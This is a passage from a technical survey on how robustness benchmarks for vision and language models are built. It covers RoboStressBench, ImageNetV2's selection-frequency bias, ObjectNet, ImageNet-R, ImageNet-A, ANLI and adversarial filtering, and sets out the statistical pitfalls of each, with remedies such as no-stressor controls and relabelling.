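In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to ImageNet-C, that its noise and pixelation only partly reflect the distortions in a robot's camera images. RoboStressBench moves closer to real photographs, the opposite direction from LAION-C. It tests vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, on scenes where a robot might have to find, handle or reason about objects.

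It covers 16 types of stress in four groups, based on the physical factors that determine how a scene looks:

- material: dark, transparent or reflective surfaces, busy textures, and objects that blend into the background;
- viewpoint: odd angles, very small objects, and objects cut off by the edge of the frame;
- lighting: too much or too little light, over the whole scene or part of it;
- geometry: hidden, deformed, stacked or crowded objects.

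Of the set's 7,183 examples, 2,596 are edited versions of ordinary pictures. The rest are 2,927 difficult pictures from existing datasets and 1,660 photographs from the internet or the team's own cameras. Wu and colleagues made the edits by giving written instructions to two AI image editors, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit. One instruction was to add a crumpled white cloth on the left of a table and leave everything else unchanged. To add clutter around an object without altering it, they outlined the object in red and told the editor to leave the area inside the outline alone and remove the outline afterwards.

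An AI editor can move or alter the object that a question is about, so the original label is less likely to remain correct than when a fixed formula adds fog. Annotators therefore checked that each edited picture showed the intended stress, that the question still made sense, and that the answer was still correct. They relabelled any object that had moved or changed shape.

The clearest results come from questions that the models answered both before and after an edit.

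| Model family | Original pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

The three Qwen families lost between 15 and 24 percentage points. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 barely changed, but they already got about nine in ten of the original questions wrong. Their scores had little room to fall, so the small change doesn't show that they are robust.

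The overall scores are harder to interpret. The best of the 16 models, a version of Qwen3.5, scored 58.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%. In about 60% of the examples, the model must locate something. When the answer is a box, it counts as correct only if the area it shares with the correct box is at least 95% of the total area the two boxes cover. GPT-5.5 met this threshold on 15.0% of boxes, but would have met a 50% threshold on 80.3%. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, which may have left models little room to reason. On the planning questions, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 99.8%, compared with 53.8% and 64.2% for its smaller versions, and better visual perception alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

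Wu and colleagues find that geometry stresses generally do the most harm to locating objects and judging where things are, while in several models material or viewpoint stresses do more harm to planning. However, most of the pictures have no unstressed version, so some of these differences may reflect harder scenes or questions.

Other recent datasets for multimodal models change fewer things at once. Wu and colleagues list VLM-RobustBench (2026), which applies many kinds of image alterations to existing visual tasks; Res-Bench (2026), which varies image resolution; and DarkEQA (2025), which tests models on questions about dimly lit rooms.

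### How distorted sets go wrong

At high severity, a distortion can destroy the information needed for the answer. Low human accuracy is a warning sign but not proof, since a machine may use traces that people miss. Li and colleagues checked how much information was left by fine-tuning a large model, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 training images with LAION-C's own distortions, which would invalidate an ordinary robustness test but suits this purpose. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the answer was still recoverable. On the strongest mosaics it reached only 47.7%, and Li and colleagues accept that these and the strongest stickers may be too hard.

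Fine-tuning can show that something in the picture still predicts the label, but it may not be the object. A dataset builder who wants to test object recognition can check this by covering the object completely and running the fine-tuned model again. If the model still scores well above chance, it is using the background to predict the label.

Software can also leave its own traces in the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues warn that compression can change results, especially for corruptions with fine detail, and applied their own corruptions in memory instead. AI editors can leave subtler marks, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edited pictures may contain some. To check for these effects, the builder can make a control set by saving clean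 images in the same format, or by asking the editor for a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different colour for a distant wall. Any fall in accuracy on these images comes from the software.

The same problem can make a remedy look more effective than it is. Wu and colleagues built a tool that identifies the stress in a picture, edits the picture to reduce it and then answers the question. The tool raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 43.2% to 49.0%. But it uses Qwen-Image-Edit, which also produced some of the stressed pictures, so part of the gain could come from the editor removing its own traces. Separate scores for edited and natural pictures would show whether this happened.

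Finally, a distortion may look like nothing a camera produces. This fault shows up when models that improve on the distorted set don't improve on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Two studies from 2020 reached conflicting conclusions about whether such gains carry over. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because gains should carry over only where the artificial corruption resembles the real one. A builder who cares about fog on a particular road should therefore photograph some and check that models rank similarly on the photographs and on the artificial fog. LAION-C can't pass this check because its distortions have no real counterparts. It is useful for comparing how well models handle strange images, but not for predicting how many errors a model will make in fog.

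## Collecting new examples under different conditions

A program can add fog to a photograph of a chair, but it can't reveal the chair's underside if the photograph doesn't show it. An AI editor could add an underside, but the test would then depend on what the editor generated. Existing photographs also reflect the habits of the people who took them. Many of ImageNet's came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and few people share a picture of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. Distorted copies of ImageNet keep the same typical angles and settings, so a model that relies on them can do well on the copies and still fail in someone's home.

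To find such failures, a builder has to gather new examples under different conditions, which gives the builder less control over what changes. A program that adds fog to an image changes little else, but a new collection changes the photographers, cameras and filters as well as the condition the builder wanted to test.

### ImageNetV2, an attempt to change nothing

Researchers had tuned classifiers against the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, so the classifiers might have become better at those pictures than at the task in general. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a second test set as much like the original as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then saw grids of 48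 candidates with a class's name and definition, and clicked on the pictures that belonged to that class. The grids and instructions closely followed the originals. Using the workers' selections, Recht and colleagues took ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

Most of the models tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, ImageNetV2, than on the original. The best classifier on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

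Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, drawn from distributions P and P′, and let R be a model's error rate. The rise in error then has three parts:

R_S′ − R_S = (R_S′ − R_P′) + (R_P′ − R_P) + (R_P − R_S).

The part R_S′ − R_P′ is sampling error, which is rarely more than one point with 10,000 pictures. R_P − R_S is the effect of tuning models to the old pictures. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than AlexNet, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had added about the same amount to every model's drop, but they concluded that most of the drop came from R_P′ − R_P, a difference between the two distributions that they had tried to avoid.

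Recht and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy on their new ImageNet test set to how they chose the pictures. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it when looking for its class. Pictures with a high selection frequency are usually easy to recognise. The researchers made three versions of the test set from the same pool of candidates, each with a different selection rule.

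| Version | Rule for choosing pictures in each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Match the spread of frequencies in the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Take pictures that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | Take the ten pictures with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

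Accuracy varied by about 14 points between versions of the dataset, although all the pictures came from Flickr and had been checked for correct labels. A builder can therefore create or remove a large "robustness gap" just by changing how strictly they filter pictures by workers' votes.

"ImageNetV2" usually refers to the MatchedFrequency version. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the new pictures appeared to be slightly easier to recognise. It was therefore puzzling that the models did much worse on them.

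### How a noisy filter made the pictures harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the match was only apparent. Recht and colleagues had about ten votes on each picture, so a picture's measured frequency could be well above or below its true frequency, the share of a very large group of workers who would select it. The errors average out over all pictures, but not over the pictures a builder picks for their measured frequency.

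As a simplified example, suppose that workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time. ImageNet has already been filtered, so 80% of its pictures are clear, compared with 20% in the raw Flickr pool. Ten workers judge each picture, and the builder tries to match ImageNet pictures that got exactly eight votes with Flickr pictures that also got eight.

| Source | Clear pictures with eight votes | Unclear pictures with eight votes | Their average true frequency |
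|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| 1,000 Flickr candidates | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Every picture in the table has a measured frequency of 80%. But most of the ImageNet pictures are clear ones that measured a little low by chance, and most of the Flickr pictures are unclear ones that measured high by chance. The builder ends up with a harder test set even though no worker was biased.

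More votes reduce the problem. In Engstrom and colleagues' simple model, the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. If n workers judge each picture, the true frequencies in the matched set follow this mixture:

[n / (n + α + β)] p_ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] p_Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers per picture, the frequencies in the resulting set look as if 29% of its pictures had come straight from the unfiltered pool. With forty workers that share falls to 9%, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

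To measure the bias in the real data, Engstrom and colleagues showed new workers pictures from both sets in the same grids, with 40 workers judging each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas in Recht and colleagues' experiment ImageNetV2's average had been two points higher than ImageNet's. Frequencies were higher overall than in that experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with good records. These differences should hardly affect the comparison between the sets, since the workers didn't know which set a picture came from.

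Recht and colleagues' data also support the explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five votes per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from about 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts. The original check had missed the bias because it used the same votes that were used to choose the pictures.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true frequencies in the two sets had matched. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 (±1.5), so the noisy filter explains about 8.1 points. The exact figure depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies. Reweighting the pictures by the 40 new votes, which still leaves some bias, reduced the drop to 5.7 points, and adding a standard correction for small samples reduced it to 4.6. In all three estimates, the filter accounts for at least half of the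 drop.

The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' findings. In their data, each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new set. After the correction, Engstrom and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.01 points (±0.09), so the drop in accuracy on the new set is no longer clearly smaller for newer models. There is still no sign that it is larger for them, as it would be if tuning to the original test images had been the main problem.

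The models did make more mistakes on ImageNetV2, but the explanation has changed. Most of the extra mistakes came from pictures that people also found less clear, although selection frequency doesn't directly measure human accuracy. Researchers still use the set. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a model that matches pictures with text, includes it as a test of natural changes in sampling and collection. The lesson for dataset builders is that the votes used to choose pictures can't also confirm that the choice worked. Confirming it requires new votes, with pictures from both sets mixed together.

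### ObjectNet and the cluttered room

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) changed the conditions deliberately. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to take new photographs at home, so that an object's background, its rotation and the camera's viewpoint would no longer be clues to what it was.

A phone app offered each worker a choice of household objects, described in a few words. For nearly all objects it showed no example, because an example might have steered workers towards one kind of chair or teapot. It then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turned to show the rotation and stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object. Workers could match a rotation to within about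 20 degrees.

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. These covered 313 kinds of object. Workers who lacked an object often photographed a picture of it on a screen, and such photographs made up 23% of the submissions. Another 20% came from centres where many workers shared the same rooms. Checkers rejected a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules, so that the set would not favour objects that people find easy to recognise.

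Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, across the 113 classes the two datasets share. Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to ObjectNet's random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. As evidence, they reported that fine-tuning classifiers on some of its photographs improved their scores only slightly. The cause is therefore unlikely to be something easy to learn, such as the look of phone photographs, but it could still be another difference from ImageNet.

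Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, observed that an ImageNet picture usually shows a single object at close range, while an ObjectNet photograph often shows a room with several. A classifier that answers "table" when the label is "banana" may therefore have correctly named another object in the photograph. Accepting the label anywhere in the model's five best guesses helps, but all five could be other objects in the room.

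Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs in the shared classes and gave the classifiers only what was inside it. This raised accuracy about 10 to 15 points above the figures Barbu and colleagues had published, leaving a gap of roughly 25 to 35 points. When Borji ran his own code on both the whole photographs and the boxes, the gain was 20 to 30 points. His code gave lower scores on whole photographs than Barbu and colleagues had reported, possibly because it didn't average over altered copies of each picture. He calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if the larger gain applied to the published scores. For bananas, accuracy was 26.9% on whole photographs and 70.3% on the boxes.

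Only part of the recovered accuracy should be attributed to a flaw in the test. Cropping tightly around an object removes the other objects, but it also removes most of the unusual background, which Barbu and colleagues had changed on purpose. Borji's comparison can't separate the two effects. He also left the ImageNet pictures uncropped. Cropping them might have raised accuracy on ImageNet too, though probably by less because the objects already fill more of the frame.

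Some of the remaining gap may have causes other than rotation and viewpoint. Borji found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hands holding them, and objects that he thought were extremely hard for people to recognise. Barbu and colleagues deliberately kept hard photographs, whereas ImageNet's makers kept only pictures that most workers recognised. The three versions of ImageNetV2 show how much such a difference in filtering can affect accuracy. ObjectNet is still good evidence that the classifiers of the time did poorly on ordinary objects in unusual positions, but its headline drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't reliably measure how much the positions alone lowered accuracy.

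### ImageNet-R and the meaning of a label

ImageNet's makers asked for "photos only, no painting, no drawings". In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) instead built ImageNet-R by collecting 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery, origami and other renditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues gathered most of the pictures by searching Flickr for the name of an object and a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the pictures that really were renditions of the object, using a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface. Graduate students checked the remaining pictures and removed any with a wrong label or more than one possible label, which should have prevented ObjectNet's problem with several objects in one picture. Hendrycks and colleagues also added line drawings from an older dataset, after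 removing mirrored duplicates, black images and a "pirate ship" class that the dataset's makers had collected incorrectly.

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes whose ImageNet images already included many renditions, such as "triceratops", and avoided distinctions that would be unreasonable in a cartoon, such as Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers. They also preferred classes with plenty of renditions to collect, since art showing strawberries is easier to find than art showing radiators. To keep this choice from distorting the comparison, they measured each model's errors on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on the photographs to 63.9% on ImageNet-R.

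The test mainly measures whether a model can recognise an object without its usual texture. An embroidered strawberry has the outline of a strawberry but the texture of thread, and classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Training on pictures with altered textures helped, as did some other kinds of augmentation. Whether the test is out of distribution also depends on a model's training data. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one large network's error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether the test was still out of distribution for that network.

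ImageNet-R labels a cartoon lighthouse as "lighthouse", although ImageNet's rules excluded such pictures from that class. The ImageNet-R rule suits a program that searches someone's pictures, but not a driverless taxi, which must disregard a stop sign printed on a shirt. A builder who copies the method should first decide whether a picture of an object counts as the object.

### Running the protocol without the stressor

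The three datasets differ most in how well anyone could separate the intended change from the rest.

| Dataset | Changed on purpose | Changed by accident | How the accident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Nothing except the individual pictures | The new pictures were harder to recognise | Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on both sets |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | More objects appeared in each picture, and some labels were wrong | Borji boxed the objects and inspected the photographs |
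| ImageNet-R | The medium, such as paint or thread | Possibly how easy the objects were to recognise, because the filters had changed | The comparison with ImageNet photographs can't reveal it |

For ImageNet-R, the missing evidence is a set of ordinary photographs found, filtered and checked in the same way as the renditions. This is a no-stressor control, and every new collection should include one. The builder runs the new protocol once with the stressor and once without it, and scores the model on both sets. If A is the model's accuracy, the total drop then splits into two parts:

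A_old − A_stressed = (A_old − A_control) + (A_control − A_stressed).

The difference A_old − A_control is the accuracy lost by collecting new examples, including any loss from accidental changes in how they were collected. The difference A_control − A_stressed estimates the accuracy lost to the stressor. For example, ImageNetV2 is in effect a control without a stressed set, and accuracy still fell by almost 12 points. A researcher who used the same procedure to collect pictures of objects in fog, and compared them only with the original ImageNet, might have blamed all of that loss on the fog.

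To build a control for ObjectNet, the same workers would photograph the same objects in their usual places, the right way up and from a normal angle. The existing photographs are a partial substitute, because each is labelled with its room, viewpoint and rotation, and some show ordinary combinations. But there are 600 combinations, so the 18,574 photographs in the shared classes would average only about 31 per combination. A tester would have to pool many similar combinations to get a reliable score.

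Hendrycks and colleagues used a control of this kind in another of their datasets, StreetView StoreFronts, where the task is to identify the type of business from a picture of its storefront. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set of 10,000 pictures had the same places, year and camera, and each of four others differed in only one of these.

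| Test set | ResNet-50's error | Change from the control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 27.2% | – |
| Old camera | 28.6% | +1.4 points |
| 2017 | 27.7% | +0.5 points |
| 2018 | 28.3% | +1.1 points |
| France | 56.7% | +29.5 points |

With sets of this size, chance could produce a difference of about 1.2 points. The year therefore made no clear difference, and the old camera made at most a small one. The error rate more than doubled on the French pictures. The control shows that the collection procedure in general didn't cause this increase, but it can't show what about France did. Hendrycks and colleagues point to different architecture and shop design, and the language on the signs may also have mattered.

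A control is useful only if it differs from the stressed set in the stressor alone. The builder should collect both sets in the same weeks, with the same workers and instructions, and mix the pictures before anyone checks them. It also helps to record how many pictures the checkers reject from each set. If they reject half of the foggy pictures because they can't recognise the object, but only a tenth of the clear ones, the remaining foggy pictures will be unusually easy and the measured effect of fog will be too small. Where possible, each worker should photograph the same object both ways, so that differences between objects cancel out.

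The control set needs to be large enough to detect the effect the builder hopes to measure. For a classifier that is about 70% accurate, a builder with two separate sets of 1,000 pictures can distinguish a drop of roughly four points from random variation. That would reveal a loss as large as the one in France, but not one as small as the old camera's.

### Recent datasets

RoboStressBench, a 2026 set of robot scenes, is partly a new collection. Wu and colleagues added photographs from the internet and their own cameras to existing and edited pictures. They meant to change the physical stress in the scene, but they also introduced an unintended change, because real scenes often contain several stresses at once. For example, a glass bottle in a dark cupboard is transparent, badly lit and perhaps half hidden. They therefore labelled each picture with several stresses and recorded which one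 dominates.

Those labels show where stresses overlap but don't separate the effects of each one. The questions may also differ in difficulty, because annotators wrote new ones for pictures that didn't already have a suitable question. The team could easily add a control for the photographs from its own cameras by moving the bottle into the light, photographing it again and asking the same question.

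*ControlledShifts* (2026) reuses about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to test models that predict where road users will go next. In each test, the scenes used for training and final scoring differ in some chosen respect. It also includes a no-shift control throughout, called UNIFORM, which divides the scenes evenly without such a difference to show how much performance varies between parts of the data when nothing has shifted.

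However, *ControlledShifts* attributes all the differences in its results to the shifts, even though each model is trained only once per setting. That claim is too strong, because D'Amour and colleagues showed that the random seed used in training can also change a model's results under stress. Training each model several times in every setting would show how much of a gap could be due to chance.

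## Selecting or writing examples that models get wrong

Classifiers already recognise most pictures in a new collection, so a builder may have to gather thousands to find a few hundred informative failures. Adversarial filtering is a shortcut in which the builder runs a chosen model on a large pool of candidates and keeps only those it misclassifies, without guessing beforehand which pictures will be difficult. But the test's contents then depend partly on the chosen model, which affects both the quality of the labels and the comparison between models.

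### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used this method to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding ones that overlap so that every error would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded candidate photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist (a site where people post and identify wildlife) and web searches.

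Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the pictures with two ResNet-50 networks, trained in slightly different ways, which classified ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if the networks got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were still far too common, so they kept at most 15 pictures for each confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked out clear pictures that showed only one class. For dragonflies, the networks cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452, and the students chose 80.

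The filter also removes pictures that a model can classify from a simple cue. A classifier may learn to label any picture of green pasture "cow", for example, and the filter removes the cows it recognises this way. But the filter removes correctly classified pictures whatever cue the networks used, so it also removes cows they recognised by shape. The remaining pictures often have misleading backgrounds or colours. For instance, classifiers had learned to associate wood with nails and snow with shovels, and they variously labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

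| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| The two filter networks | 0%, by construction |
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| A newly trained ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained first on about 14 million pictures | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152, a later design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of these classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students scored about 90% on ImageNet-A. The models in the table date from 2012 to about 2020, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Many newer models have learned from huge web collections, which could include some of these photographs.

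Two other results suggest that the failures had no simple fix at the time. AugMix, which had reduced errors on ImageNet-C by 8.9 points, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to only 3.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the rest. The errors on these images are therefore unlikely to share one cause that a model can quickly learn to correct.

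### ANLI and the writers who tried to fool a model

A filter can only choose from existing examples. To build Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write new ones. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

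When the model was wrong, two other people labelled the pair. If both agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a genuine error, and if they disagreed, a third person broke the tie. In one passage, for example, melee weapons were described as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis was that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model answered "entailment", but two of the three checkers agreed with the writer that it was a contradiction.

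After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger model and asked the writers to fool it. They set aside confirmed errors from each round as test data.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa, a stronger model | RoBERTa, retrained with round 2's examples |
| Average tries per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
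| Examples the model appeared to get wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that checkers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Target model's accuracy on the round's test set | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa trained on all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The target models in rounds 2 and 3 score above zero because each attempt was against one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The confirmed error rate rose slightly in round 3 because Nie and colleagues added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

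The RoBERTa model in the last row scored about 91% on MultiNLI but did much worse on the later ANLI rounds, even after training on ANLI. Adding ANLI to the training data did raise RoBERTa's accuracy on Naik and colleagues' number test, from 62.1% to 80.6%. Like the ImageNet-A scores, these results come from models of that time.

### CATS4ML

People can also search existing data for a model's mistakes. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes CATS4ML, a contest held in early 2021. Participants searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million pictures with machine-made labels, for pictures they thought might be mislabeled. The contest covered 23 labels, including "bird", "coach" and "funeral". The ten participants submitted 13,683 valid picture-label pairs, 10,668 of them distinct.

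Parrish and colleagues had 19 to 33 ratings for each pair. The raters clearly agreed that the label applied in 4,300 cases and that it didn't in 2,264, but reached no clear agreement in the other 4,104 (38%). Ambiguity depended heavily on the label. For "coach", 187 of 215 pairs were ambiguous, compared with 67 of 877 for "chopsticks", probably because a photograph rarely shows what someone's job is. Parrish and colleagues trace such disagreements to how a picture depicts the label, to the raters' backgrounds and to the definition of the task. For instance, raters may disagree about whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird, and the same question applies to ImageNet-R's cartoon lighthouse.

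The participants were looking for difficult pictures, so 38% is not the rate of ambiguity in Open Images as a whole. Searching for model errors tends to bring in ambiguous pictures. A dataset builder who had kept every submission as a model failure would have penalised models on thousands of pictures whose answer people disagreed on.

### Why selected errors include so many bad labels

Wrong labels cause a similar problem, even if the original pool has few of them. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 items are mislabelled, and that the model answers those correctly but errs on 8% of the other 9,800, which is 784 items. The 200 correct answers look like errors because they disagree with the labels. A builder who keeps all the apparent errors gets 984 items, of which about 20% are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the original pool.

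In general, if a share q of the pool has wrong labels and the model's true error rate is e, the share of wrong labels among the selected items is

q / (q + (1 − q)e).

A stronger filter makes fewer real errors, but the label faults stay. With the same pool of 10,000 items, the result is as follows.

| Model's true error rate | Real failures kept | Label faults kept | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
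| 20% | 1,960 | 200 | 9% |
| 8% | 784 | 200 | 20% |
| 2% | 196 | 200 | 51% |
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

Selecting only the items that several models get wrong can further raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose two models each err on 8% of the 9,800 correctly labeled items but share only half of those errors. Requiring both to fail leaves 392 real failures and the same 200 mislabeled items, so 34% of the selected items have wrong labels.

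In ANLI, checkers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent model errors in round 1 and about 51% in rounds 2 and 3, when the models were stronger. Some of these examples were ambiguous rather than mislabeled, and writers had an incentive to submit doubtful examples because each confirmed error earned them a bonus. Still, without the checkers, about half of the test items from the later rounds would have been doubtful. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, likewise found many faulty tests among the problems that models often failed.

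The remedy is to have every selected item checked again, preferably by people who can't see the original label or the model's answer. In the first example, this means checking 984 items instead of 10,000. If the checkers catch 95% of the faults and keep all the real failures, ten faults remain among 794 items, or about 1.3%. Checking seems to have worked for ANLI, where an expert examined 500 development examples from each round and thought only 3–4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label.

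### Whether the test is fair to every model

Even when the labels are correct, comparing models on filtered data can be unfair. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this by filtering the same data with each of 18 language models. The data came from two language inference datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

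AFLite uses a model to turn each example into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only those numbers. It removes a test example as too easy if most of these classifiers answer it correctly, rather than relying on the model's own answers. It repeats this process until few easy examples remain.

Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MultiNLI examples, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after Phang and colleagues filtered the set with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the test was filtered with the pretrained network it was built on.

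Some of the reshuffling could be due to chance. After filtering with strong models, nearly all scores on the inference sets lay between 35% and 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so a few answers could move a model several places. But chance alone would sometimes have moved a model up when it was tested on examples filtered with that same model. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. Combining several models into one filter might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would not solve the problem of disputed examples.

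ANLI shows signs of the same unfairness. When both models were trained on the same data, including all of ANLI, RoBERTa did better than XLNet on MultiNLI and on ANLI's round 1. But on rounds 2 and 3, where the writers had been trying to fool RoBERTa, XLNet scored 50.7% and 48.3% to RoBERTa's 48.9% and 44.4%. This evidence is weaker than that from the filtering experiments because writing new data is expensive, so Phang and colleagues could examine only two of their 18 models as targets for writers.

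In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object more broadly that finding examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A model can do well on such a test just by making different mistakes from the model used to select the examples, since examples that would expose its own mistakes may have been left out.

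Suppose a filter model gets 800 of 10,000 items wrong, and those 800 become the test. Model A also gets 800 of the 10,000 wrong, including 600 of the test items. Model B gets 1,000 wrong, but only 300 of them are in the test. Model A is more accurate on the full pool, with 92% to B's 90%, but on the test it scores 25% and B scores 62.5%. A laboratory could therefore gain more on the leaderboard by making its model's errors differ from the filter's than by improving its overall accuracy.

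Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering can remove whole skills that the filter model has already mastered, so a later model might lack one of those skills without scoring any lower. ANLI shifted in this way, with reasoning about numbers appearing in 38% of sampled examples in round 1, 32% in round 2 and less than 20% in round 3. The new sources of text in round 3 may explain some of the decline. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labelled all of ANLI's development examples by the kinds of inference they require, which lets testers score models on each kind separately and see which kinds are scarce.

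The objection matters most when people treat the score as a measure of general language understanding, which is what Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks to measure. A stress test has the narrower purpose of finding failures, and 500 genuine failures of a medical classifier are still failures even if the set omits everything the classifier does well. Bowman and Dahl also see a place for contests that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. Such contests avoid testing every system on the errors of one.

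### How far transfer answers the objection

Models that were not used in the filtering also misclassify many of ImageNet-A's pictures, an effect called transfer. If the pictures were hard only because of accidents in the training of two particular networks, a newly trained ResNet-50 should have recognised many of them, but its accuracy was 2.2%. DeiT-base has a very different design, with no convolutions, and still got 72% wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably conclude that these models share weaknesses.

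Examples that fool one model may also fool others without being equally hard for all of them. ResNet-50 is about 20 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues used only ResNet-50s to filter the pictures for ImageNet-A, which may have put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, or the pictures may simply be too hard for both networks. Testing these explanations would require filtering the same candidates with a different kind of model and checking whether the ranking changed, as Phang and colleagues did with text.

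Transfer also does not show that the labels are right, because every good model would be marked wrong on a picture of a lynx labelled "Persian cat". The students' review guards against such errors, and their estimated accuracy of about 90% suggests that most of the labels are right. Transfer does not resolve the point about missing skills either, because pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly are absent whichever model is tested.

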